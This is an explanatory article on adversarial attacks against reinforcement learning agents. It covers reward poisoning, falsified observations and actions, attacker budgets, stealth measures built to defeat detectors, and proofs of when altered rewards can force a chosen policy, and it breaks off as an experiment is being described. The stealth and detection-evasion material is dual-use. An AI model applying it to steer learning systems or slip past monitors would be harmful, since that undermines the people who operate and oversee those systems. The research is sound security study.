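# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents through rewards, observations and actions

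## Reinforcement learning and the signals an attacker can alter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being given the correct actions in advance. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The method has produced strong players of Go and Atari games, and engineers apply it to robots, driving and recommendation systems. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the information flowing into or out of an agent, which is then called the victim. The attacker may only want the victim to perform badly, or may want it to adopt a particular behaviour, called the target policy and written π†.

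In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce the learning problem to three signals between an agent and its environment: the agent's actions, the states on which it bases them, and the rewards that define its goal. An attacker can interfere with any of these signals.

### A robot in a corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging point in cell 5. The robot can move left or right. Reaching the charging point gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Every other move gives a reward of −0.1, including a move left from cell 1, which only bumps the robot into the wall. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar corridor, with an attacker who wants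 the robot to learn to hit the wall.

In each turn of the loop, the robot starts in a state s, say cell 2. Its sensors deliver an observation of that state, it chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The observation matches the state when the position sensor works, but in general the two differ. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) treat the observation as a random draw that depends on the true state. The distinction matters because an attacker can falsify an observation without changing the state.

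The mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

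G = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, the policy "always go right" earns −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458 from cell 1.

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and Q* is the Q-value when the policy followed afterwards is the best one. In cell 1, going right has a Q* of 0.458. Going left has a Q* of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458 = 0.312, since the robot bumps the wall and then makes the same trip. An attacker who wants the robot at the wall has to overcome the difference of 0.146.

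### Learning the values

The robot starts out knowing neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and corrects a single entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and is zero if the episode has ended. The bracket is a new estimate of the return, which combines the reward received with the table's current estimate for the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. According to *Learning from Experiences*,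 a page of the online textbook at artint.info, the table approaches Q* only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With a fixed α, the entries eventually fluctuate near the right values without converging.

A learner also needs a measure of how much it lost while learning. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, use regret, which they define without discounting:

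Regret(T) = ρ* · T − (total reward received in T steps)

where ρ* is the best policy's average reward per step. If the corridor robot restarts in cell 1 whenever it has charged, the best policy earns 0.7 every four moves, so ρ* is 0.175, and a robot that has collected 150 after 1,000 moves has a regret of 25. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than T. A regret of 250 after 100,000 moves would fit that description. A regret of 2,500 would mean that the robot still wastes as much per move as it did at the start.

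The no-regret guarantee concerns the rewards the learner receives, so if an attacker has substituted a different reward function, the learner approaches the best policy for the substitute.

### Networks and recorded data

A table works for five cells but is impractical for a video game. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their agents the last four screen images at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values per decision. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes Q-values from the raw input, or in some algorithms the action probabilities directly, so it produces an answer even for screens the agent has never seen.

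The best-known design is the deep Q-network (DQN), which *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its Q-value and the same target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). An older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, supplies the second term so that the target doesn't shift with every update. The agent stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to be good training data. DQN also clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

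When an agent stores its values in a table, one corrupted reward damages only one entry at first, but in a neural network it changes weights that are used for every state. The agent can also train on the same corrupted experience many times if it is stored in the replay memory. Reward clipping limits the effect of a single altered reward, provided the clipping happens after the point where the attacker intervenes. The network also has a weakness known from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer.

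So far the agent has learned online, from its own moves as it makes them. It can also learn from an earlier log of moves by another policy or a human operator, which is called batch or offline reinforcement learning. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that first estimates the environment from such a log and then computes the best policy for that estimate. The learner estimates the reward for each move from each cell by averaging the rewards recorded for it. If the log holds ten moves right from cell 1, lowering one of their rewards by 4 therefore shifts the estimate as much as lowering all ten by 0.4.

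Zhang and colleagues consider the batch attacker's problem easier because the attacker can see all the data at once. An online attacker must alter each reward as it arrives, before knowing where the victim will go next. However, an online attacker can watch the victim learn and adjust the attack in response, and once the victim starts to behave wrongly, it collects different experience.

### Where an attacker can reach the loop

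Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors, its sensors and the computation of its reward as part of the environment rather than the agent, even if that computation happens inside the machine. An attacker can therefore do a lot of harm without altering the learning algorithm.

Reward poisoning alters the rewards a victim receives while it is learning. Sometimes an attacker can do this without breaking into the system. Zhang and colleagues describe a chatbot that learns from users' reactions, where a hostile user feigns anger at a friendly remark and the system records a negative reward. They cite Microsoft's Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release in 2016. Tay is closer to an analogy, because hostile users steered a system that learned from them but did not adjust a numerical reward.

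An observation attack changes what the victim perceives without changing the true state, for instance by altering camera pixels or a position reading. An action attack replaces or alters the victim's chosen action before it reaches the environment (in a physical system, before it reaches the actuators). One intrusion can corrupt two signals. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) gives the example of a drone whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination, so an attacker who spoofs the GPS signal corrupts the reward. If the drone also steers by GPS, the same spoofing corrupts its observations.

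The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists the environment and the policy itself as targets. Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change the transition probabilities, which in inventory management would mean influencing supply and demand. To the victim, this can look the same as an action attack. If a robot commands "right" and ends up further left, it can't directly tell whether someone hijacked its motor or the floor moved.

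### Changing a policy and misleading one

The timing of a change matters as much as the signal. Suppose the corridor robot's table is already correct and α = 0.5. The robot moves right from cell 1 and should receive −0.1, but an attacker lowers the reward by 0.4, to −0.5. The new estimate is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.058, where 0.62 is the value of cell 2, and the entry for "right" falls from 0.458 to 0.258. The entry for "left" is still 0.312, so the policy in cell 1 changes from right to left. On its next visit to cell 1, the robot turns left and hits the wall, even though the attacker does not interfere then.

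If the robot keeps learning from uncorrupted rewards, it recovers quickly. Bumping into the wall lowers the entry for "left" to 0.247, below the 0.258 for "right", and the robot goes right again. But if training had ended just after the corrupted update, the deployed robot would have kept walking into the wall from cell 1 long after the attack.

Attacks on observations and actions can also corrupt learning, through other parts of the same formula. Suppose the robot in cell 2 chooses "right", but the attacker sends "left" to the motors and the robot lands in cell 1. The update attributes this worse outcome to the action the robot chose, so the entry for "right" drops from 0.62 to 0.466 even though every reward was genuine. A false reading of the next cell causes a similar error through the term max Q(s′, a′).

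After training, when the policy is fixed, altered rewards have no effect because the policy doesn't use them. Altered observations can still change the agent's actions, but only if the policy chooses different actions for different observations. In the original corridor, the best policy goes right in every cell, so a false position reading makes no difference. If the charging point is moved to cell 3, the best policy goes right in cells 1 and 2 and left in cells 4 and 5. An attacker can then report cell 4 whenever the robot is in cell 2. The robot turns left into cell 1, reads its position correctly there, returns to cell 2 and gets the false reading again. Falsifying every second observation therefore keeps it from ever charging. The attack leaves the policy unchanged, so the robot reaches the charger within two moves of the attacker stopping. Swapping the motor command in cell 2 would have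 the same effect without going through the policy, whereas an altered observation, as Schott and colleagues point out, affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision.

The example also shows how these attacks differ from fooling an image classifier, where each mistake is independent. An agent's wrong move changes what it faces next, so the effects of perturbations compound along its path. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point central to its review of the field.

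Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, divide attacks into training-time and test-time (also called deployment-time) attacks. The division is less clear for agents that keep learning after deployment, since they are open to both, so anyone assessing an agent needs to find out whether its policy is really frozen. Backdoor attacks also involve both stages, because the attacker plants the backdoor during training and triggers it later.

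### Flawed rewards and legal opponents

An agent can go wrong without an attacker. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The program receives exactly the signals its designer specified, and the specification is at fault. A learner cannot tell a badly designed reward from a poisoned one, since both enter the update as r, but the two problems need very different remedies. The designer of the chess program must rewrite the reward, while the owner of a poisoned agent must protect the channel that carries it. Accidental corruption is an intermediate case. Huang and Zhu distinguish their work from research by Everitt and colleagues on rewards corrupted by sensor errors and software bugs, because only an attacker corrupts rewards in pursuit of a goal.

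Designers also alter rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ma and colleagues distinguish it from poisoning by its goal, since shaping is meant to help the agent reach the same best policy sooner rather than lead it to a different one.

The other neighbouring case is an opponent in a game. Gleave and colleagues trained players to defeat a particular victim, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that the approach works even on victims that had trained by self-play (against copies of themselves) to withstand opponents. Such a player makes only legal moves, and the victim loses even though its observations are accurate and its commands reach the game unchanged. Demontis and colleagues classify this as a test-time attack that changes the environment, which is reasonable for a survey. Defenders still need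 to distinguish it from tampering with signals, because securing sensors, motors and reward channels does not protect against an opponent's legal moves.

### From game screens to poisoned rewards

Rakhsha and colleagues trace the idea of steering a learner through changed rewards back to papers from 2008 and 2009, but the present field grew mostly out of work on image recognition. Once neural networks had learned to play Atari games from the screen, researchers worried that they shared image classifiers' sensitivity to tiny changes in the input. In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir altered the frames that a DQN received while it was learning to play Pong, but did not change the score. Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had already finished training. In March, *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced attacks made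 only at selected moments and attacks that lure the agent towards a state picked in advance.

Attacks on rewards came next, starting with bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a few options and there is no changing state to track. In June 2019 Huang and Zhu analysed Q-learning under falsified costs (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed), and in October Ma and colleagues attacked learners that use recorded data. Between those two papers, *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) examined attacks on the action signal, which control engineers had studied but which had received little attention in deep reinforcement learning. Two papers of March 2020 extended poisoning to online learners. Zhang and colleagues let the attack depend on the victim's current Q-table, while Rakhsha and colleagues targeted no-regret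 learners and allowed changes to either rewards or transitions. Few researchers worked on these attacks at first, and Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison co-wrote both papers as well as the 2019 work on recorded data. The literature review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) continues with Liu and Lai's 2021 work on action poisoning, then turns to groups of agents that learn together.

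## Specifying the attacker: access, knowledge, aim and budget

Whether an agent is robust depends on the attacker. A policy may withstand sensor errors of one centimetre but not two, or keep its return high while an attacker steers it down a chosen street. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Anyone assessing a reinforcement learning agent has to specify these too. They also have to state the attacker's budget, because an attacker without limits can always win.

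### Access and knowledge

An attacker who can change a signal can't necessarily read it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who reads and alters the agents' observations, like someone intercepting network traffic, from one who alters them without seeing them, like someone spoofing GPS from a distance. Neither attacker sees the agents' actions or rewards.

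Timing matters too. Some bandit algorithms rely on random choices to limit the harm from corrupted rewards. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), this protection fails if the attacker sees the learner's choice before altering the reward. In *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on camera images, the attacker must finish altering each frame before the next step, without seeing future frames.

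The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't fully specify what an attacker knows or can do. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) call an attacker white-box if it knows the environment, the victim's algorithm, its earlier policies, or all of these. Their black-box attacker knows none of them but observes every state, action and reward. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) also assume that the black-box attacker lacks the memory and computing power to learn from past steps. The black-box attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can train a substitute for the victim and design the attack against it, even if the substitute uses a different learning algorithm. A specification should therefore list what the attacker sees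 and can compute. Starting with a white-box attacker is sensible because a policy that survives a poorly informed attack may still have weaknesses that a better informed one would expose.

### Damage, a chosen policy or a safety violation

The attacker may aim to cause damage or to make the agent follow a target policy π†. An attacker with a target policy may care about only a few states, so Zhang and colleagues let π† assign a set of acceptable actions to each state. In the corridor, the set for cell 1 could contain only "left", while the sets for the other cells contain both moves.

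Controlling what a victim learns doesn't always reduce its reward. Liu and Lai describe an attacker who swaps two actions, so that when the victim chooses the target action, the environment receives the best action, and vice versa. The victim learns to choose the target action, but its expected reward stays the same because the environment still receives the best one.

A successful attack can also cause damage that a test measuring only return would miss. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tries to increase safety violations, which the system counts separately, while leaving the reward unchanged.

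### Four ways to count what an attack costs

Most budgets limit either how much data the attacker can touch or how far the attacker can move it, as *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes. Xu and colleagues use one of each: the largest change to any single reward, and the number of steps with a changed reward. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, instead add up the size of all the changes:

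C = Σ | r − r̂ |

where r is the true reward, r̂ the reward the victim receives, and the sum runs over every step of every episode.

The number of steps on which the victim departs from the target policy measures how well the attack works, not how much the attacker changes. Liu and Lai call the number of changed actions the cost and the number of departures the loss. Their swapping attack has a small loss but a very large cost, because the attacker has to intervene almost every time the victim follows the target policy. Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" for the number of rounds in which the victim's Q-table disagrees with the target, so their figures aren't directly comparable with costs that count changes.

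The table below compares two invented attacks on the corridor robot over 10,000 steps. The outcomes in the last row are also invented.

| Measure | Attack A: lower 50 rewards by 0.4 | Attack B: lower 400 rewards by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change at one step | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Total size of changes | 20 | 20 |
| Number of changed steps | 50 | 400 |
| Steps off the target policy | 300 | 9,500 |

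A limit of 20 on the total size of the changes permits both attack A and attack B. A per-step limit of 0.1 rules out A, and a limit of 100 changed steps rules out B. The right limit depends on the channel. The per-step limit matters most if the system rejects implausible rewards, while the limit on the number of changes matters most if the attacker pays people to leave false ratings.

The period that a budget covers can also decide the result. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a fixed total for all of training. An attacker who alters every reward runs out early, and the genuine rewards that follow help the victim correct its policy. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) also considers a budget that refills at every step, as it might for an attacker whose battery keeps recharging.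 *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), on driving policies, caps the number of altered observations per episode. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attacker can corrupt only a fraction of steps, and its budget is a soft limit enforced by a penalty.

Theoretical papers often state how the attack's total cost grows instead of setting a fixed limit. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable if both the total cost and the number of episodes in which the victim departs from π† grow more slowly than the total number of episodes, T. A cost of 2√T would meet the cost condition. It comes to 200 after 10,000 episodes and 2,000 after a million, so the cost per episode falls from 0.02 to 0.002. Such a result is of little use for judging a short run, where even a slowly growing cost may exceed the attacker's budget.

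### Stealth depends on who is watching

Many papers treat a small change as a stealthy one. *CIVA* limits each pixel's change to 24 on a scale of 255, on the grounds that larger changes are obvious to the eye and much smaller ones barely harm the agent. The limit therefore partly reflects how large a change the attack needs, so it would be a poor guide to what a security camera operator would notice.

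*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines stealth by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between what the victim experiences with and without the attack. If the divergence is zero, no detector can do better than guessing.

Their smallest example has two starting states, A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state, takes one action and receives a reward. Its expected return is 1 without an attacker and 0 if the attacker always reports the wrong state. But then the victim sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which it can detect over many episodes. A more careful attacker always misreports A and misreports B only half the time. All reports of A now come from B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which matches the normal frequency of reports. The victim's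 expected return is then 1/6, compared with 0 under the detectable attack.

Other definitions assume a weaker observer. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines an attack as stealthy if the reward stays normal, but such an attack evades only a monitor that watches rewards. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) limits the statistical evidence an attack leaves on average, so a single run can still leave strong evidence by chance.

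The victim's own training matters as well. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who takes control of a system and feeds its agent invented sensor readings. The attacker generates the readings from an imperfect model of the environment. The agent checks whether each Q-value still matches, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Their method guarantees detection without false alarms, given enough data, exactly when

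Φ_min > 2 (1 + γ) ε̄

Here ε̄ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values, and Φ_min is the smallest shift in expected return, across all states and actions, caused by the attacker's modelling error. With γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.19. Halving ε̄ halves the threshold, so an attack that is stealthy against a badly trained agent may be detectable by a well-trained one.

### The best attack as a decision process

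McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, put all these choices except the victim's learning into one model. They divide each time step into four parts, with one opportunity for the attacker in each:

1. The environment enters a state s. The attacker can change it to s†, for instance by pushing the robot into another cell.
2. The environment produces an observation o. The attacker can replace it with o†, and the victim then chooses an action a from π(o†).
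3. The attacker can replace a with a†. The environment produces a reward and the next state from a†.
4. The attacker can replace the reward r with r†, which the victim receives.

A set B defines the changes the attacker can make at each point. It can depend on everything that has happened so far in the step, so the permitted false observations can vary with the true state. If the attacker can't alter a signal, B contains only the genuine value.

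If the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is in effect part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own. At each of the four points, the attacker knows the situation, has a set of options and can assign probabilities to what follows. For example, after sending the observation o†, the attacker knows that the victim will choose action a with probability π(a | o†). Earlier time steps don't affect that probability, because the victim has no memory and isn't learning.

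The reward g encodes the attacker's aim. If the aim is to damage the agent's performance, g = −r. If it is to make the agent follow a target policy π†, g = 1 when the action matches π†(s) and 0 otherwise. McMahan and colleagues split each time step into four parts, and the attacker collects g in the fourth. They discount by γ^(1/4) per part so that the discount over a full step is still γ. With γ = 0.9, the discount factor per part is about 0.974.

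The attacker needs one state for every possible situation at each of the four points. With 10 environment states, 10 observations, 4 actions and 2 reward values, that gives:

- 10 states of the form s
- 10 × 10 = 100 of the form (s, o)
- 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 of the form (s, o, a)
- 10 × 10 × 4 × 2 = 800 of the form (s, o, a, r)

The total is 1,310, so a laptop can solve the problem exactly with standard planning methods. The size grows only polynomially with the four numbers, so the same is true of many larger tables. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the best attack by using ordinary reinforcement learning against the victim. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how to compute the worst observation attack on a fixed policy. The four-part model extends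 this to the other signals and to any combination of them.

McMahan and colleagues tried the method on a 10 × 10 grid. The victim has 20 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 for entering lava. Without an attacker it earns 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored regions. The best observation attack reduced the return to −100 and the best action attack to −160. Moving the victim directly reduced it only to 0, although this sounds like the most powerful attack, because the victim walked straight out of the lava again. Where the attacks can be computed, it is therefore better to rank an agent's exposed signals that way than by intuition.

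The two reward formulas need care when the attacker can alter rewards or actions. The r in −r is the reward the victim receives after tampering, so an attacker facing a fixed policy can score well just by lowering this reward, even though the policy never uses it. To measure real damage, an assessor should use the true reward. The formal definition compares π†(s) with the action that the environment receives, whereas Liu and Lai compare it with the action that the victim chooses. Their swapping attack therefore succeeds under their definition but fails under the formal one.

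### The defender moves first

A defender chooses the policy, and an attacker can then study it. McMahan and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender looks for

π* ∈ arg max_π min_{ν ∈ BR(π)} V₁(π, ν)

where ν is an attack, BR(π) the set of attacks that serve the attacker best against π, and V₁ the victim's expected return. The minimum matters when several attacks suit the attacker equally well, in which case the defender assumes the one that hurts most. Preparing for one known attack isn't enough, since the attacker can switch to another, or can even advertise a false plan to lure the defender into a weaker policy.

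Observation attacks make the problem much harder because the victim must act on information the attacker selected. In the corridor with the charger in cell 3, a robot that remembered moving right from cell 1 could reject the false report of cell 4, since one move can't take it that far. In general, the best defence therefore depends on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

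The problem is still hard when the policy ignores the history. Zhang, Chen and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which false observations reduce the normally best policy to a return of zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns something. They also prove that no memoryless policy may be best from every state, because improving the return from one state can lower it from another. McMahan and colleagues avoid that conflict by averaging over starting states, but finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, even approximately, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

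The proof starts with any decision problem in which the agent sees only a partial observation o(s) of the state s, as when a robot can't tell two corridors apart. This problem can be recast as an observation attack in which the attacker's only feasible option in state s is to show o(s). Because the attacker has no choice to make, finding the best defence is the same as solving the original problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. The difficulty therefore comes from the victim's poor information and remains even when the attacker is completely predictable.

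If the victim always sees the true state, the defender can work backwards from the last step. Suppose three commands lead to future returns of 10, 6 and 0, and the attacker can turn the first into the third but can't change the second. In the worst case the commands are worth 0, 6 and 0, so the victim chooses the second. Repeating this calculation for each state and each earlier step takes polynomial time, provided the run has a fixed length and the rewards take finitely many values (or the attacker can't alter them). If the attacker only wants to cause damage, the problem can also be solved efficiently for runs without a fixed length. McMahan and colleagues leave open whether a policy with memory could guarantee more.

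On the grid, the computed defence takes a route between the two unmonitored regions and still earns 3. This defence works only if the map of those regions is correct.

### When the assumptions fail

The set of feasible changes B is an input to the model, and in practice someone has to guess it. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the defender knows the perturbation limit ε or an upper bound on it, and excludes changes that exceed it, including image alterations made with diffusion models. Guessing too low can weaken a defence. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* describes algorithms whose guarantees hold up to an assumed budget, beyond which their regret may grow in proportion to the number of steps. If B is very large, the defender may give up clean return to guard against impossible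 attacks. The shape of B also strongly affects which policy is best, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes, so a single number for its size isn't enough.

B also describes one step at a time. If a limit applies to the whole run, the attacker must keep track of how much of it is left. With a limit of 50 changes, the number left can take 51 values, so the 1,310 states become 66,810. That is still manageable, but statistical stealth adds far more states. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that if the victim tests its history for signs of an attack, the attacker's state must include that history. With 10 possible observations and 4 possible actions, there are over 100 million histories after five steps. The attacker may also need to randomise, as in the example with states A and B, whereas the four-part model always has a best attack that doesn't.

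A victim that is still learning breaks the assumption of a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues handle this by adding the victim's current Q-table to the attacker's state. For 10 states and 4 actions, the table has 40 entries, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible tables. The attacker's problem is still a Markov decision process, but it is now too large to solve exactly. McMahan and colleagues allow a victim with a short, finite memory. If it remembers its last three observations, the number of states grows from 1,310 to 1.31 million.

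Deep reinforcement learning has the same problem when the policy is fixed. An Atari agent's observation contains 28,224 brightness values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^28,224 possible observations. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number is too slow to run, so researchers train neural networks to find strong attacks instead. If a network fails to find a damaging attack, one may still exist.

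In the model, the attacker also sees every true state, observation, action and reward. This is a safe assumption if the attacker's aim is damage, because an attacker who sees less but can make the same changes can't do more harm. Assuming that the defender knows the attacker's aim is riskier, because a defence computed for an attacker who wants the robot at the wall may do badly against one who wants it to run out of power. A defender who is unsure can plan for an attacker who wants maximum damage, which guarantees a minimum return whatever the real aim is. If that minimum is too low to be useful, McMahan and colleagues recommend better detection, which reduces the set of changes an attacker can risk.

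## Checking whether altered rewards can force a chosen policy

Computing the best attack on a victim that is still learning is usually too hard, but checking whether any attack can succeed is much easier. Suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. Zhang and colleagues proved that there is a value of Δ below which no attack can make a Q-learning victim adopt the attacker's chosen policy π†, and a higher value above which some attack always can. Both values can be calculated from the Q-values of the unattacked environment.

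### How far altered rewards can move a Q-value

The proof compares the victim with two imaginary learners that start with the victim's initial Q-table and take the same actions. At each step, the first receives the true reward plus Δ, and the second receives the true reward minus Δ.

All three tables are equal at the start. Suppose at some step no entry in the victim's table is higher than the same entry in the first learner's table. The next update combines the old entry, the reward and the highest entry for the next state. None of these is larger for the victim than for the first learner, so the new entry isn't larger either. By induction, no entry in the victim's table is ever higher than the first learner's. The same reasoning shows that no entry is ever lower than the second learner's.

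The imaginary learners are easy to analyse because their rewards change by a constant amount. An extra Δ at every step is worth at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

so the first learner's entries settle no more than Δ/(1 − γ) above Q*, and the second learner's no more than Δ/(1 − γ) below it. In the long run, the victim's entries therefore satisfy

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

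The attacker can move an entry by up to 10Δ when γ = 0.9 and up to 100Δ when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for agents that plan far ahead.

Huang and Zhu had already found a "robust region" of falsified costs within which an attacker can't obtain its target policy. They assumed that the attacker always changes the cost of a given action in a given state in the same way, so Q-learning still converges. The later proof doesn't rely on convergence, so it also covers an attacker who keeps varying the changes and prevents the Q-table from settling. It does require the victim to keep trying every action in every state, with a learning rate that shrinks over time, but not too quickly (1/t is suitable). With a fixed learning rate and random rewards, the table's entries would keep fluctuating and could cross the bound.

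### Where attacks must fail and where one must exist

To make the victim prefer a worse action, the attacker has to close the gap between two Q-values. At best, it lowers the better action's entry by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises the worse one's by the same amount. If the gap is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ), the attack fails. This gives two thresholds:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, in any state, between the best and second-best actions

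Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, in any state, between the best action and the best one that π† allows

Below Δ₁, the victim eventually learns the best policy despite the attack. Between Δ₁ and Δ₂, it may learn a worse policy, but not π†, because in at least one state π† requires a larger shift than the attacker can produce.

The threshold for guaranteed success, Δ₃, uses the same gap as Δ₂ but multiplies it by (1 + γ)/2. The ratio of Δ₃ to Δ₂ therefore depends only on γ. It is 19 when γ = 0.9 and 199 when γ = 0.99.

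Suppose an agent has a single state and two actions, A and B, which pay 1 and 0.5, and an attacker wants it to choose B. With γ = 0.9, Q* is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for A and 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 for B, a gap of 0.5. The attack is guaranteed to fail if the limit on how much the attacker can change each reward is below 0.025, and guaranteed to succeed if that limit is above 0.475.

To prove the second claim, Zhang and colleagues construct an attack by starting from the Q-table the attacker would like the victim to learn. In the states that matter to the attacker, they add Δ/(1 + γ) to the true Q-values of the actions π† allows and subtract it from the others. They then work out the rewards that would produce this table:

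R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ × (expected highest Q′ in the next state)

If Δ is 0.57, the shift is 0.3 and the desired entries are 9.7 for A and 9.8 for B. The corresponding rewards are 9.7 − 8.82 = 0.88 and 9.8 − 8.82 = 0.98. The attacker therefore subtracts 0.12 from every reward for A and adds 0.48 to every reward for B. No change can exceed the shift plus γ times the shift, which equals Δ.

This recipe works in any environment, but here it changes the rewards more than necessary. Both actions lead back to the same state, so only the immediate rewards matter. The attacker can make B's reward higher than A's by lowering A's and raising B's, each by slightly more than 0.25. For a fixed attack, meaning one that ignores what the victim has learned, 0.25 is the exact threshold.

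The attack is guaranteed to fail only for limits below 0.025, a tenth of 0.25, because the bound treats the two entries separately. An attacker can push A's entry down by 10Δ by lowering all future rewards, or push B's up by 10Δ by raising them, but it can't do both at once because A and B share the same future. The theorems don't establish whether a learner-adaptive attack could succeed for limits between 0.025 and 0.25.

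Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions have very different values. This helps only if the attacker's changes don't grow with the rewards. If a designer multiplies users' star ratings by ten, for example, any false ratings are multiplied too.

### A five-state test

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on a chain almost identical to the corridor. The last move carries a penalty of 0.1 like the others, so the total reward for reaching the charging point is 0.9. Each episode starts in cell 4, next to the charger. The target policy is to go left in cell 1, into the wall, and right everywhere else.

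In cell 1, Q* is 0.385 for going right and 0.247 for going left, a gap of about 0.139. Multiplying this gap by 0.05 gives Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.0069, and multiplying it by 0.95 gives Δ₃ = 0.132. The first two thresholds are equal because π† differs from the best policy only in cell 1, where a wrong move loses the least value. A further threshold of 1, found by simulation, is the limit at which the hand-built learner-adaptive attack can make every change it needs in full.

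The victim started with a table of zeros, took a random action 10% of the time and used a fixed learning rate of 0.9. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

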